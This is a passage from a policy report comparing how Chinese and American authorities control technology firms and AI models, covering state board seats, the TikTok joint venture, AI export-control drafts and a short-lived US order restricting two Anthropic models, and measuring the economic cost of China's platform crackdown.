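The state also invests in AI on a much larger scale, as *How Beijing became China's biggest tech venture capitalist, from AI to chips* (Chen, 2026) describes. City government funds have invested in the model developer Zhipu, for example. These funds are ordinary investors that hope their shares will rise, much like the state-owned shareholders in Ant's lending company. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, kept control by leading its 2026 funding round himself, according to *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry* (Jiang, 2026).

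There appear to be no public reports of the state holding a special management share in a specialist AI model company. ByteDance comes closest because it makes the chatbot Doubao, but there is no published evidence on whether Wu is told about decisions on it. The state may have less need for a director at specialist AI companies because officials can already question a model with its filters off before launch. They probably learn more about its answers that way than they would from a board meeting.

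### Party committees

The Party's constitution requires a Party organisation in any company with at least three Party members, and the Company Law obliges companies to support the organisation's activities. In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major matters, but in a private company the organisation's formal role is to guide and supervise the company in obeying the law and to lead the trade union, and it has no vote on the board.

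ByteDance already had a Party committee when regulators closed its joke app, Neihan Duanzi, in April 2018 over vulgar content. ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, apologised publicly and promised to strengthen Party work and increase the number of content reviewers from 6,000 to 10,000. The committee had evidently not kept the company in line with officials' wishes, but the order to close the app brought these promises within days.

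Research on Party control provides little evidence about private technology firms. *Political Party and Firm Value, Evidence from Control Shift in SOEs* (2025) uses share prices to study a reform that formally moved control of decisions in state-owned enterprises from government agencies to the Party. No equivalent reform has reached ByteDance or Alibaba.

### What a director can see

A rule works only if someone outside the company can detect a breach, which is hard when the duty is as vague as the ban on addictive models. A director can ask about a product before launch without having to meet a legal threshold, and can object to things no rule forbids.

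Directors see what managers bring to the board, such as budgets, acquisitions and new products. Engineers don't ask the board how much weight a feed should give a comment compared with a repost. If Meituan had a state director, that person would probably hear about a plan to promise 30-minute deliveries, but probably never about a four-minute cut to the base time on one route.

Companies don't publish their board minutes, so outsiders can't tell whether a state director has ever used a veto. At Weibo, the board seat does not seem to have replaced ordinary enforcement. WangTouTongDa bought its stake in 2020, with the right to appoint a director and veto some content decisions. In December 2021 the CAC fined Weibo 3 million yuan and disclosed that its Beijing office had already penalised the company 44 times that year. In September 2025 the CAC acted against Weibo again, over celebrity gossip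 on the hot-search list, the company's most visible ranking. Weibo's violations might have been worse without the director.

The evidence that a tiny official stake can work is better in corporate governance. *Governance by One-Lot Shares* studies an experiment in which a quasi-official investor held a very small number of shares in listed Chinese firms. These firms had more dissenting votes from independent directors than other firms, less diversion of company money by controlling shareholders and less manipulation of reported earnings. The investor could use published accounts and securities law. A director who wanted to check a feed would need something similar, such as notice before the company changed what the feed optimises, the results of the company's experiments, and engineers who could interpret them. The reported rights in ByteDance and Weibo include none of these.

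### When the regulator is also a shareholder

The CAC set up the fund that owns 1% of ByteDance's Chinese business, and it also approves ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao, and competing chatbots. The financial interest is small. The greater problem is that an inspector who finds fault with a feed may be criticising something the state's director approved. A competitor that was refused a filing number would also have reason to suspect favouritism, even if there was none.

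A board seat also blurs responsibility. When a regulator fines a company or orders it to change, the company can identify the decision and challenge it in court. A director's objection is an internal matter, so the company and its users probably have nothing to appeal. If a topic disappears from a hot-search list, outsiders cannot tell whether a manager, the director or a CAC official removed it.

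The stakes also reduce foreign trust. A Legis1 briefing on Chinese platforms and TikTok mentions the 1% stake, the board seat and Douyin Information Service's licences to some of ByteDance's core Chinese technology. TikTok explained that the stake concerned only Chinese media licences, but this did not reassure American officials, who were worried about whom ByteDance would obey.

### The law against TikTok and a year of delay

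In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, which barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok unless its owner completed a "qualified divestiture" by 19 January 2025. *Application of the No TikTok on Government Devices Act* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, sets out the two conditions for such a divestiture. The app must no longer be under a foreign adversary's control, which generally means that foreign persons from such a country own less than 20%. The American business must also have no operational relationship with its former affiliates, which rules out cooperating with them to run the recommendation algorithm.

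TikTok sued, and on 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law, relying on Congress's concern that China could collect data on 170 million American users. Congress had also written the law to cut TikTok's link to ByteDance's algorithm. The government argued that China might secretly manipulate the feed, but the Court did not decide whether that fear would have been enough on its own to uphold the law.

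TikTok went offline for less than a day, which showed that the government could stop the service, but President Trump then chose not to stop it. The law allowed a single extension of up to 90 days, yet Trump issued five orders delaying enforcement. The last moved the deadline from 16 December 2025 to 23 January 2026, Chain Store Age reported. Edward Markey (2026), a Democratic senator who had opposed the law, called the delays illegal in a letter to the new company.

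### The joint venture

ByteDance completed the deal on 22 January 2026, a day before the deadline. Oracle, the private equity firm Silver Lake and the Abu Dhabi investment firm MGX each hold 15% of the new company, TikTok USDS Joint Venture. Other new investors hold 5%, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold 30.1%, according to TechInformed. ByteDance keeps 19.9%, just under the legal limit. Trivium China's *TikTok announces deal to keep its US operation* (2026) points out that this makes it the largest single shareholder. TikTok's chief executive, Shou Chew, has one of the seven board seats.

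The division of work below follows the venture's own announcement, Silver Lake's *TikTok USDS Joint Venture LLC Established in Compliance with U.S. Regulatory Requirements*. Axios' *TikTok divestiture deal closes* (2026) reports the licence.

| Function | Who has it |
|---|---|
| American users' data | The venture, in Oracle's cloud |
| Content moderation | The venture |
| Retraining, testing and updating the algorithm | The venture, using American users' data |
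| Checking source code | The venture, with Oracle's help |
| Rights to the original algorithm | ByteDance, which licenses it to the venture |
| Advertising, e-commerce and links to the global app | TikTok's existing American companies, which are outside the venture |

ByteDance therefore keeps much of the commercial side of a business that the deal valued at about $14 billion. China had restricted exports of recommendation technology in 2020, so a licence may have been the most it would accept. Gordon (2026), in *Why China’s ByteDance could be a big winner in its TikTok deal*, says the arrangement looks a lot like one ByteDance proposed years earlier.

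### What retraining changes

A recommendation system's code determines which videos it considers, which signals it uses and what it is designed to increase, such as viewing time. Training then sets the model's internal numbers from records of what users watched. Retraining on American data replaces those numbers, but if the venture keeps ByteDance's code and targets, the new model will still be trained to increase the same things, and any separate rule that boosts or hides particular videos will remain.

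Finding such a rule means reading the code. Markey's letter cites a Justice Department official who told a court in 2024 that TikTok had about two billion lines of code and that Oracle estimated a review would take three years. Reviewers would have to read about 1.8 million lines a day, including weekends, while new updates kept arriving. Markey also wrote that if ByteDance sent a harmful change inside an urgent security fix, the venture would have to either release it unread or leave users exposed. He asked whether retraining would cover the whole recommendation system, which data it would use and when it would finish.

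The official was criticising an earlier plan under which ByteDance would still have owned the American business. The new owners are better placed, because a reviewer who finds a suspicious rule now works for a company that can remove it. That advantage depends on how much of the system the venture understands and runs itself.

The government has accepted the venture's account. In March 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel advised that a federal ban on TikTok on government devices no longer applied. It reasoned that a 19.9% stake without control is not ownership under the ban, and that ByteDance no longer "developed" the app because the venture was retraining the algorithm. It relied on a letter from the venture's own general counsel and conceded that different facts could undermine its reading. Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026) mocked the argument for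 redefining the word "owned". The administration had lifted the restrictions by August (Sunil, 2026, *Trump lifts TikTok ban on federal devices after ownership transfer*).

A change of owner also raises the question of what the new owners want. One expert in Chatham House's *Deal reached on TikTok* (2026) noted that Trump had praised the new co-owners as "Great American Patriots", which may worry people who fear further politicisation of social media. The venture now sets the moderation rules, and Congress did not require it to be politically neutral.

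### Washington's own shares

The US government took no shares in TikTok, but it has bought into other technology companies. In August 2025 it agreed to turn $8.9 billion of federal grants into a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel. That is about ten times the usual Chinese stake, but it gives the government much less say, because it has no board seat and promised to vote with Intel's board on most matters. In December 2025 it agreed in principle to invest up to $150 million in xLight, a start-up that develops lasers for making chips.

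Other Western golden shares carry vetoes, but these protect jobs or factories and give governments no say over algorithms. The US government has one in U.S. Steel, and Britain obtained one in Royal Mail in 2025 that covers changes to the company's headquarters or tax residence, according to Caixin Global's *With Golden Shares, Governments Rewrite the M&A Rulebook* (2026).

### Who decides what the feed shows

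Board seats have probably given Chinese officials more influence over what ByteDance and Weibo allow on their platforms, and earlier warning of major plans. There is no sign that the seats give the state control of ranking formulas, and the CAC already had stronger tools for controlling content. The American restructuring went further by transferring control of data and moderation to the venture. However, the US government has no director in the venture, and its public case that the algorithm is safe relies on what the venture told it.

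Outside researchers could test the American result without seeing any code by creating matching accounts in the United States and in Britain, where ByteDance still runs the feed, and counting how often each is shown videos about Taiwan or Xinjiang. They would have to repeat the test as retraining proceeds and allow for differences in what people in the two countries post. If the feeds diverged on those subjects but remained similar on cooking and football, the venture would probably have changed something that mattered. Similar feeds would be harder to interpret, since there may have been no manipulation to remove.

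## Controlling the export of models

Export law gives a government a say over who may receive a technology, whoever owns it. China could therefore limit exports of recommendation technology without needing a share in a company or a seat on its board. These limits probably shaped the TikTok deal.

### The catalogue and the 2020 addition

China's Ministry of Commerce and Ministry of Science and Technology keep a catalogue of controlled technologies. Companies may not export anything in its prohibited class, as the commerce ministry explained in July 2025. They need a licence to export anything in the restricted class, and may export everything else once they register the contract.

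CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025) notes that the catalogue doesn't describe how officials decide on a licence. State Council regulations set out that process. The company applies to the commerce ministry, which has 30 working days to decide. If the ministry approves, it issues a letter of intent, and only then may the company begin substantive negotiations with the foreign buyer. After signing a contract, the company applies for the licence itself. Until the licence is granted, the buyer can't be sure that the seller will be able to deliver.

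In August 2020 President Trump signed an order banning transactions with ByteDance, to take effect in 45 days. On 28 August, three weeks after the order, China's ministries added "personalized information push service technology based on data analysis" to the technologies whose export is restricted, according to Clifford Chance's *The Legal Landscape for Artificial Intelligence in Mainland China*. The entry named no company, but it covered TikTok's recommendation algorithm, the asset a buyer would have valued most. Licensing a technology abroad also counts as exporting it, so the 2026 TikTok deal presumably needed Beijing's approval too.

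Export controls let the state block a transfer, but they don't reveal to officials how a feed ranks videos or change what people in China see.

### The draft of October 2026

On 16 October 2026, in the Ministry of Commerce's Announcement No. 48 (2026), the two ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to the catalogue, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. Fourteen would be prohibited and 26 restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). According to Clifford Chance's guide to earlier versions of the catalogue, the prohibited class contained no AI technology.

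For models, agents and hacking tools, the class depends mainly on the data and the purpose:

| Subject | Prohibited | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Large models | Trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law | Trained on "important data", the next category down, or above set limits of size or capability |
| AI agents | Built only or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Other agents above a set performance level |
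| Cybersecurity | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI that helps find software vulnerabilities |

The draft also covers the design of AI chips and the fast connections that join them into large clusters.

玉渊谭天's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from a social media account of the state broadcaster, lists the limits for large models:

- more than 10^26 floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of computing, in training;
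- more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training;
- capability among the top ten in the world.

A model apparently has to meet only one of the draft's criteria to be restricted, since 财新网's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026) reports that the draft restricts models with more than 2 trillion parameters and mentions no other condition. If so, a small model trained on important data would also need a licence.

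Much of what Chinese AI companies sell abroad would stay outside the controls. The ministry's spokesperson said the controls depend on whether restricted technology leaves China. Foreign customers who use a restricted model through an app, a website or an API (an interface that lets other software send requests to the model) receive only its answers. Installing the same model on computers abroad would count as an export. The spokesperson mentioned only restricted models, so companies can't assume that the exception also covers prohibited technology.

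The exception is large for a policy that the ministry justifies partly by the danger of AI-made malicious software, because a foreign attacker who can send requests to a capable model doesn't need to own it. The export rules would rely on the company's own safeguards to stop such an attacker.

In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limiting overseas access to China's most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Companies warned regulators that tighter controls could slow innovation and make it harder to compete abroad, according to TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology*. Two lawyers who took part in the consultations told the state media account 玉渊谭天 that the AI entries had kept changing since the first version and that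 the published draft reflected many of the companies' requests. State media have reason to present the ministry as responsive to companies, but the October text differs from what officials discussed in July, which supports the lawyers' account.

### The registration duty

One part of the announcement took effect immediately. Until the revised catalogue is in force, a company must register with the commerce ministry before it exports any listed technology. The duty also covers exports that had begun but were not complete by 16 October. It applies in four cases:

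1. The company transfers ownership of the technology abroad.
2. It licenses the technology for use abroad.
3. The owner of the technology, or whoever controls it, becomes a foreign entity.
4. The ministry tells the company to register.

When registering, the company states who will receive the technology, in which country and for what use, and how much it expects to earn. It decides for itself whether its technology is on the list. The announcement does not require approval, so registration gives officials information and some warning but no explicit power to refuse. As with the algorithm register, officials depend on the company's own description.

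By 23 October, DeepSeek and MiniMax, another model developer, had registered and then published models and licensed them abroad, according to 玉渊谭天. An open release is hard to record on the form because it has no single recipient or destination. EconoTimes reported in *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 also became available for download within a week of the announcement.

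Comments closed on 15 November. There appear to be no public reports of a final catalogue by early December, which would leave registration as the only part in force. The short silence doesn't suggest that the ministries have dropped the plan, since they took about a year to finalise an earlier draft published in December 2022.

### Worked example: Kimi K3

In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot released Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. At the time, it was the largest open model in the world, according to Science and Technology Daily's *国产开源大模型参数规模冲击新高度* (2026).

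K3 exceeds the limit of 2 trillion parameters by 40%. Compliance is easy to check, because anyone who downloads a model's weight files can count its parameters. The limit is also easy to avoid, because a company can design its next model with 1.9 trillion. A better-trained model of that size might be more useful to a foreign buyer than K3.

A common estimate of training compute multiplies six by the number of parameters in use and the number of tokens, or word fragments, in the training data. Suppose K3 trained on 40 trillion tokens. If all its parameters worked on every token, the total would be 6 × 2.8 trillion × 40 trillion, or about 6.7 × 10^26 operations, nearly seven times the limit of 10^26. But very large open models usually use only a small share of their parameters for each token. If K3 used 100 billion at a time, the total would be 2.4 × 10^25, about a quarter of the limit. These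 token and activation figures are assumptions, but they show that the same model can pass one test and fail another. An inspector would need Moonshot's training records to settle the compute figure.

Whether a model passes the top-ten test depends on who does the ranking and on which tasks. It also depends on what rivals release, so a company can't know in advance whether its model will qualify. A model may drop out of the top ten within months, but its parameter count stays the same. An obsolete model with 2.8 trillion parameters would therefore still need a licence until the ministry removed outdated technology from the catalogue, as it has promised to do.

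K3 therefore meets at least one test, but the draft would not control it, because its weights are already public. A new, unpublished model of the same size would face different treatment depending on how Moonshot offered it abroad:

| What Moonshot does with the new model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Sells access through an API, app or website | Not an export of the model |
| Runs it in its own cloud abroad | Export, with an automatic licence available |
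| Publishes the weights for anyone to download | Export, with an automatic licence |
| Installs it on a foreign bank's servers without publishing it | Export that needs an ordinary licence |
| Sells the technology to a foreign company | Export that needs an ordinary licence |

Moonshot would need an ordinary licence to give the weights to one bank under a contract that could limit their use, but only an automatic one to release them to everybody. This is odd if the aim is to keep powerful models out of foreign hands. It makes more sense as industrial policy, because open models win foreign users and developers for Chinese companies, while a private sale of the same technology may help only the buyer.

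Once the weights are public, no ministry can recall them. A developer in Brazil can copy the files, alter them and pass them on without involving Moonshot. The state can still stop Moonshot from publishing the next version, and it can control whatever the company kept back, such as its training data or methods. To stop a dangerous model from spreading, however, officials would have to test it before release and be ready to refuse permission. Automatic licences leave little time for this, since the ministry says companies can obtain them almost as soon as they report an export.

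The prohibited class could matter more to open models. A strong general model may be able to write malicious code even though it was not built to. If officials treated such a model as malicious-code technology, Moonshot could not publish it. If they counted only specialised tools, the ban would not cover general models that can do the same work. Companies must judge for themselves, which is probably why they were waiting for clearer operating guidance, as the lawyers told 玉渊谭天.

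### Washington's order to Anthropic

Four months before the Chinese draft, the US government used export law to restrict privately owned models overnight. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, to stop foreign nationals from using its two newest, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Fortune (2026) reported that the order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, saying the order was so broad that it had no choice. Its less powerful models stayed available.

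The department relied on rules that let it require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2026). The department imposed the requirement in a letter to one company, without first writing a general rule. US export law also treats the release of controlled technology to a foreign national inside the country as an export, which is why the order applied to Anthropic's staff.

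The department claimed authority over an AI model as a controlled item and treated giving someone access to a model as an export. Mayer Brown called both steps novel, and both are open to challenge. A user who sends Mythos a question receives an answer but never holds the weights. The order also shut out Canadians and Britons, although its stated legal ground concerned a few hostile countries.

The government had not published the order when Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* examined it. The analysis describes a concern about a jailbreak, a way of getting a model past its safeguards. A jailbreak could justify urgent action if the model had dangerous hacking capabilities, but it works equally well for an American user.

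The Commerce Department terminated the order on 30 June, after 18 days, according to Digital Policy Alert. Its reasons are unclear, because without the order's text outsiders can't compare the original reason with what had changed by the end of June. If the problem was a jailbreak, better safeguards could have solved it within that time. The department may also have reversed the order because it kept a leading American product away from American customers.

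### Speed, appeal and foreign trust

| Point of comparison | United States, June 2026 | China, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Effective the same day | A month for comments on the catalogue, but registration began at once |
| Reach | One company, two models | Every company with a listed technology |
| Online use by foreigners | Treated as an export | Excluded for restricted models |
| Company's remedy | Appeal within the Commerce Department; very limited review by courts | Administrative review or a lawsuit over a licence or registration decision |
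| Effect on service | Both models offline for everyone | None reported |

The American order was faster because the department skipped steps that would have exposed the order's weaknesses. Consultation would probably have shown within days that Anthropic could not separate foreign users from citizens. A narrower first order, covering named countries or new accounts, would have done less damage while officials investigated. China's ministries spent months on their draft and avoided that mistake, though they were not dealing with an emergency.

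Neither company has a strong legal remedy. Congress exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so an American company would have to rely mainly on constitutional claims or argue that the department had exceeded its powers. Anthropic did not object to the government having the power to block models, but asked for a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts" (quoted in EIN Presswire, *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5*, 2026). A Chinese company has a clearer formal right to sue, but it would be suing a government whose approval it also needs to launch its chatbot.

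Foreign customers of Fable 5 lost access overnight through no fault of their own, and learned that their access depended on the Commerce Department as well as on Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that check users' nationality. Such checks would let a company obey a future order without disconnecting Americans, but would also make foreign customers easier to cut off.

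A foreign bank that runs K3 on its own servers doesn't face this risk, because Beijing can't switch off its copy, though the bank may not get the next version. A bank that uses a Chinese model through an API has weaker protection. The ministry has chosen not to count that access as an export, but it could reverse that decision, as the discussions in July suggest.

There is little evidence on whether customers lost trust. A useful test would compare how many foreign and American business customers renewed their contracts before and after June 2026, both at Anthropic and at an American rival that received no order. If foreign renewals fell only at Anthropic, customers probably blamed the company's position. If they fell at both, the order probably damaged trust in American models generally.

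## Bearing the economic cost and deciding when to ease

The American order against Anthropic lasted 18 days, and its cost remains unclear. China's crackdown on its internet platforms lasted more than two years, and economists have measured its effects on share prices, profits, venture investment and new firms. A government that finds such costs too high will relax its controls, and companies watch for signs that it is about to.

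### What investors lost

China's large technology companies lost about $1.1 trillion of market value between the halt of Ant's listing and July 2023, according to Inquirer's *Beijing's regulatory crackdown wipes $1.1 trillion off Chinese Big Tech*. After SAMR published draft antitrust rules for platforms in November 2020, internet companies including Tencent, Alibaba, Meituan and JD.com lost $260 billion in two days, Fortune (2020) reported. But Pfizer had announced a successful vaccine trial that week, and investors around the world were selling shares in companies that had gained from lockdowns.

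A comparison with other Chinese shares removes the effect of some of these shocks. Between February and August 2021, an index of 98 large Chinese companies listed in the United States fell 52%, while the main index of shares in Shanghai and Shenzhen fell 18%, according to Fortune (2021). The 34-point gap reflects regulation, but also an American threat to delist Chinese companies, which hardly affected firms listed only on the mainland.

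Event studies narrow the comparison to a few days. Researchers estimate how a share would normally have moved with the market, subtract this from its actual movement, and add up the differences to get its abnormal returns. *The Alibaba Antitrust Saga* (Khoo, Lai and Tian, 2025) applies this method to SAMR's exclusivity case. When SAMR announced its investigation on 24 December 2020, Alibaba's abnormal returns were between -8.6% and -18.2% in Hong Kong and between -8.3% and -13.9% in New York. When SAMR announced the fine in April 2021, the shares gained up to 7.3% in Hong Kong and 9.2% in New York. The paper attributes the rise to the vagueness of the law, which had left investors fearing something worse than a fine of 4% of domestic sales.

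The $2.78 billion fine was only 4.2% of the value Alibaba lost around the two announcements, by one estimate, which implies a loss of about $66 billion. Not all of that loss was a response to the antitrust case, because Alibaba owned about a third of Ant, and regulators summoned Ant on 26 December, before the markets had reopened after Christmas.

Huang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Antitrust Regulations on Firm Market Value*, compared Chinese and American platforms from 2010 to 2022. They found that a Chinese platform's shares fell when an investigation into it began and rose when it ended, whereas American and European actions had only minor effects on American platforms. They suggest that investors think the Chinese authority has more discretion. The two studies differ on rivals. Khoo and colleagues found mixed results for them at the start of the Alibaba case, while *Regulating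 big tech in China*, a summary by Huang's co-author Zhao, describes a gain and gives a figure of 12%, though it prints the number with a minus sign.

Estimates over longer periods are less reliable. Khoo and colleagues put Alibaba's abnormal loss over the whole investigation at 17% to 25%, but JD.com, which SAMR was not investigating, lost 17% to 20%. Most of Alibaba's loss may therefore have come from something that affected the whole industry. *Causal Inference in Financial Event Studies* (Goldsmith-Pinkham and Lyu, 2025) shows that bias in event studies is particularly severe over long horizons and in volatile periods, and the crackdown was long and the market volatile.

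Khoo and colleagues also built a "synthetic Alibaba" from data on similar companies, and estimated that the case had reduced the real company's gross profit margins by 7% to 9%. That could be a sign of success, because if merchants can sell elsewhere, Alibaba has to compete for them, and some of what its shareholders lose goes to merchants and shoppers. Falls in market value therefore probably overstate the cost to the country.

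### Fewer investors and fewer new firms

Lost start-ups are a more direct cost to the economy. SAMR's antitrust guidelines for platforms, which took effect on 7 February 2021, aimed partly to open markets that the giants dominated. In *When Platform Antitrust Chills Entrepreneurship*, Rong, Sokol and colleagues summarise a test of whether this worked. They compared 41 industries in which Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance, Didi, Meituan or JD.com had a strong presence with 127 in which none of them did, looking at how each group changed between the year before the guidelines and the year after. This difference-in-differences design uses the second group to estimate what would have happened to the first without the guidelines.

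*Antitrust Platform Regulation and Entrepreneurship* concludes that the guidelines weakened entrepreneurship in the industries exposed to them. Monthly investments in these industries fell 22.66% relative to other industries, mainly in early-stage funding, and the number of new firms fell 17.37%. New firms there also became less likely to resemble the big platforms.

A working version, *Antitrust Platform Tech Regulation and Competition* (Rong, Sokol and colleagues, 2023), gives the averages behind this result. It counts every investor in a deal separately and leaves out investments by the six platforms, which the guidelines restricted directly.

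| Monthly average per industry | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Investments, 41 exposed industries | 3.43 | 3.08 |
| Investments, 127 other industries | 3.84 | 5.18 |
| New firms, 41 exposed industries | 5.91 | 2.90 |
| New firms, 127 other industries | 5.84 | 3.93 |

Investment in the exposed industries barely changed while investment elsewhere grew by about a third, so the "decline" mostly reflects growth that these industries missed. This is consistent with Caixin's *China Venture Funding Hits Record $131 Billion Despite Crackdown* (2022), which reported that venture investment rose by about 50% in 2021. New firm formation fell by half in the exposed industries and by a third in the others.

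The result held up in several checks. When the researchers picked 41 industries at random, 500 times, the average effect was close to zero. Dropping six education industries hit by the July 2021 ban on private tutoring made little difference. Counting deals instead of investors reduced the estimated effect on investment by about a third.

The study cannot separate the effects of the guidelines from those of the rest of the crackdown, because the Ant case, the Didi review and the new data laws affected many of the same industries in the same months. It also covers only one year after the change, so it would have missed start-ups that took longer to move into the space the giants had left.

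### Separating regulation from other shocks

No study isolates regulation's share of the $1.1 trillion. The effect of the American delisting threat is the hardest to separate out, because the threat grew over the same period. The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which became law on 18 December 2020, bars a company from American exchanges if US inspectors cannot check its auditors for three years in a row. *The Cost of Potential Delisting of U.S.-Listed Chinese Companies* (2024) finds that these companies' shares lost 51% on average between that date and August 2022, while other Asian shares listed in the United States lost 10%. It attributes the fall to the Act, but the period begins six days before SAMR opened the Alibaba case. To check for causes specific to China, it also looks at shares listed in Shanghai, where there was no similar fall. But the largest platforms were not listed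 there, so this check would have missed the effect of the crackdown.

*From Wall Street to Hong Kong* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2023) comes closer to isolating the delisting threat. It starts from 2 December 2021, when the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted its final rules for enforcing the Act. Over the next three months, Chinese companies listed in both New York and Hong Kong did 8% to 15% better than those listed only in the United States, and 7% to 10% worse than similar companies listed only in Hong Kong. All three groups faced Chinese regulation, so these gaps mostly measure the American threat. But Chinese policy may also have played a part, because Didi announced within a day of the SEC's decision that it would leave New York.

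The threat also affected the companies' operations. Liu and Wu (2025), in *Foregone Growth and Missing IPO*, estimate that after the Act, growth in the operating results of US-listed Chinese firms fell by 12 to 17 percentage points relative to peers in Hong Kong.

The IMF observed that the measures against technology companies had increased policy uncertainty, and that financial stress among large property developers had added to it. MacroPolo (2025) points to a more gradual problem, market saturation, which was already reducing the internet giants' revenue growth.

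| Other cause | Timing | How far the studies remove it |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic | From early 2020 | Rong and colleagues remove effects common to all industries, but not an online boom that faded in 2021 |
| US delisting threat | Law in December 2020, final rules in December 2021 | Chen and colleagues estimate it separately for three months |
| US interest rates | Rises began in March 2022 | Rong and colleagues' data end in January 2022; event studies cover only days; the $1.1 trillion total includes the full effect |
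| Market saturation | Gradual | Rong and colleagues find that investment diverged in the month the guidelines took effect, which is too sudden for saturation |

The evidence that regulation did harm is therefore strongest for early-stage investment in 2021.

### A cycle or a plan

Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor, attributes both the severity of the crackdown and its end to how the Chinese state makes decisions. *Agility Over Stability* (Zhang, 2022) lists five features under the acronym HAPPY: a hierarchical process, adaptable top leaders, parochial regulators, pliant firms, and a public that has to "yelp" to be heard.

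In Zhang's account, a few leaders hold most of the power but are chronically short of information. While they favour an industry, regulators leave it alone and its problems grow. When the problems become too large to ignore, the leaders change course and regulators rush to follow. Companies give in instead of fighting in court, so little slows the crackdown until its damage becomes obvious to the leaders. They then ease the crackdown, and the cycle can begin again. Zhang later reduced the model to hierarchy, volatility and fragility, and explained it in an interview with Tech Policy Press.

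In the rival account, the crackdown served Xi Jinping's plan to move capital from consumer apps to "hard" technology such as chips and new materials. Fortune (2021) reported that Jude Blanchette, a China specialist at a Washington think tank, said "Xi doesn’t care whether people can have their meals delivered 14% faster" and that Xi was happy to see money steered elsewhere. Noahpinion's *Why is China smashing its tech industry?* quotes the analyst Dan Wang, who wrote in 2020 that China's leaders had come to value hard technology more than digital products.

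Supporters of this view can cite a speech Xi gave in April 2020, seven months before the Ant case, in which he said that "the real economy is the foundation of our economy" and that China must not neglect manufacturing (English text in China Daily, 2021). The Party journal Qiushi published the speech just as regulators summoned Ant (Bishop, 2020, *Xi’s April speech; Ant Financial gets a regulatory reminder; Census begins*). But in the same passage Xi praised China's internet economy and called for faster digital development, so the speech was hardly an instruction to shrink the platforms. A writer in The Wire China called the move from soft to hard technology an "easy narrative" that had been convincing at first.

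Both accounts allow for a shift in investment, so the shift itself cannot settle the question. According to a summary of Zhang's book *High Wire* by the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations, the crackdown also steered investors towards hard technology. The accounts differ on whether the leaders intended this. Three other kinds of evidence would help more.

Timing is one way to tell whether China's leaders were following a plan, in which case they should have kept up the pressure until capital had moved, or reacting to events, in which case they should have relaxed when the losses became alarming. An index of US-listed Chinese internet shares fell 52.2% between 17 February 2021 and 15 March 2022, according to Zhao. On 16 March, Vice-Premier Liu He promised that regulators would finish correcting the large platforms quickly and offered support for overseas listings. This timing fits Zhang's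 cycle well.

Rong and colleagues initially left out 16 industries covered by "Made in China 2025", the state's plan for advanced manufacturing, then added them back as a check. If investors had been rushing into these favoured industries, the gap between exposed and other industries should have widened, but it shrank by about a tenth. This is weak evidence against such a rush, since the researchers counted investments rather than the money invested, and eMarketer's *China's tech startups generated a record $131B in 2021* reports that Chinese chip firms raised $8.8 billion from venture investors in 2021.

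The best evidence would be an internal order from before November 2020 telling regulators to redirect investment, but none appears to have become public. Without one, Zhang's account better explains the timing and the methods. The leaders' preference for hard technology probably made the losses easier for them to accept, and Blanchette's remark implies no more than this.

### How China eased

The crackdown continued for a time after Liu's promise, and the CAC fined Didi four months later. China Briefing's *Is China’s ‘Tech Crackdown’ Over?* (2023) describes the signs of relaxation that followed, including Didi resuming new registrations and 87 new video game licences by February 2023.

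On 7 July 2023, the day regulators fined Ant, the PBOC said that most of the main problems in the platforms' financial businesses had been corrected. Regulators would now supervise the industry as a whole instead of concentrating on particular companies. Tencent said it expected "normalized regulation" (Chen and Liu, 2023, *Ant Group gets 'very manageable' $984 million fine*), and Alibaba's shares rose more than 6%. The following Wednesday the state planning agency praised both companies for their contribution to innovation.

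Normal supervision was stricter than the rules of 2019. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics called it "the permanent installation of a much higher regulatory barrier". Investors also remained cautious. BNN Bloomberg (2024) reported that in September 2024 Alibaba was still worth over $600 billion less than before the crackdown, and Tencent had lost $500 billion since January 2021.

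The clearest political signal came on 17 February 2025, when Xi met private entrepreneurs in Beijing and told them that their difficulties were temporary. Jack Ma attended, as did Tencent's Pony Ma and DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng, whose company had become famous a few weeks earlier. The six business leaders who spoke ran companies in telecoms equipment, electric cars, agriculture, chips, robots and consumer electronics. None ran an internet platform, which suggests that the state had forgiven the platforms but still preferred other industries. A week later Alibaba promised to invest at least 380 billion yuan in cloud computing and AI over three years, though competition from DeepSeek may explain that decision as well as the meeting does.

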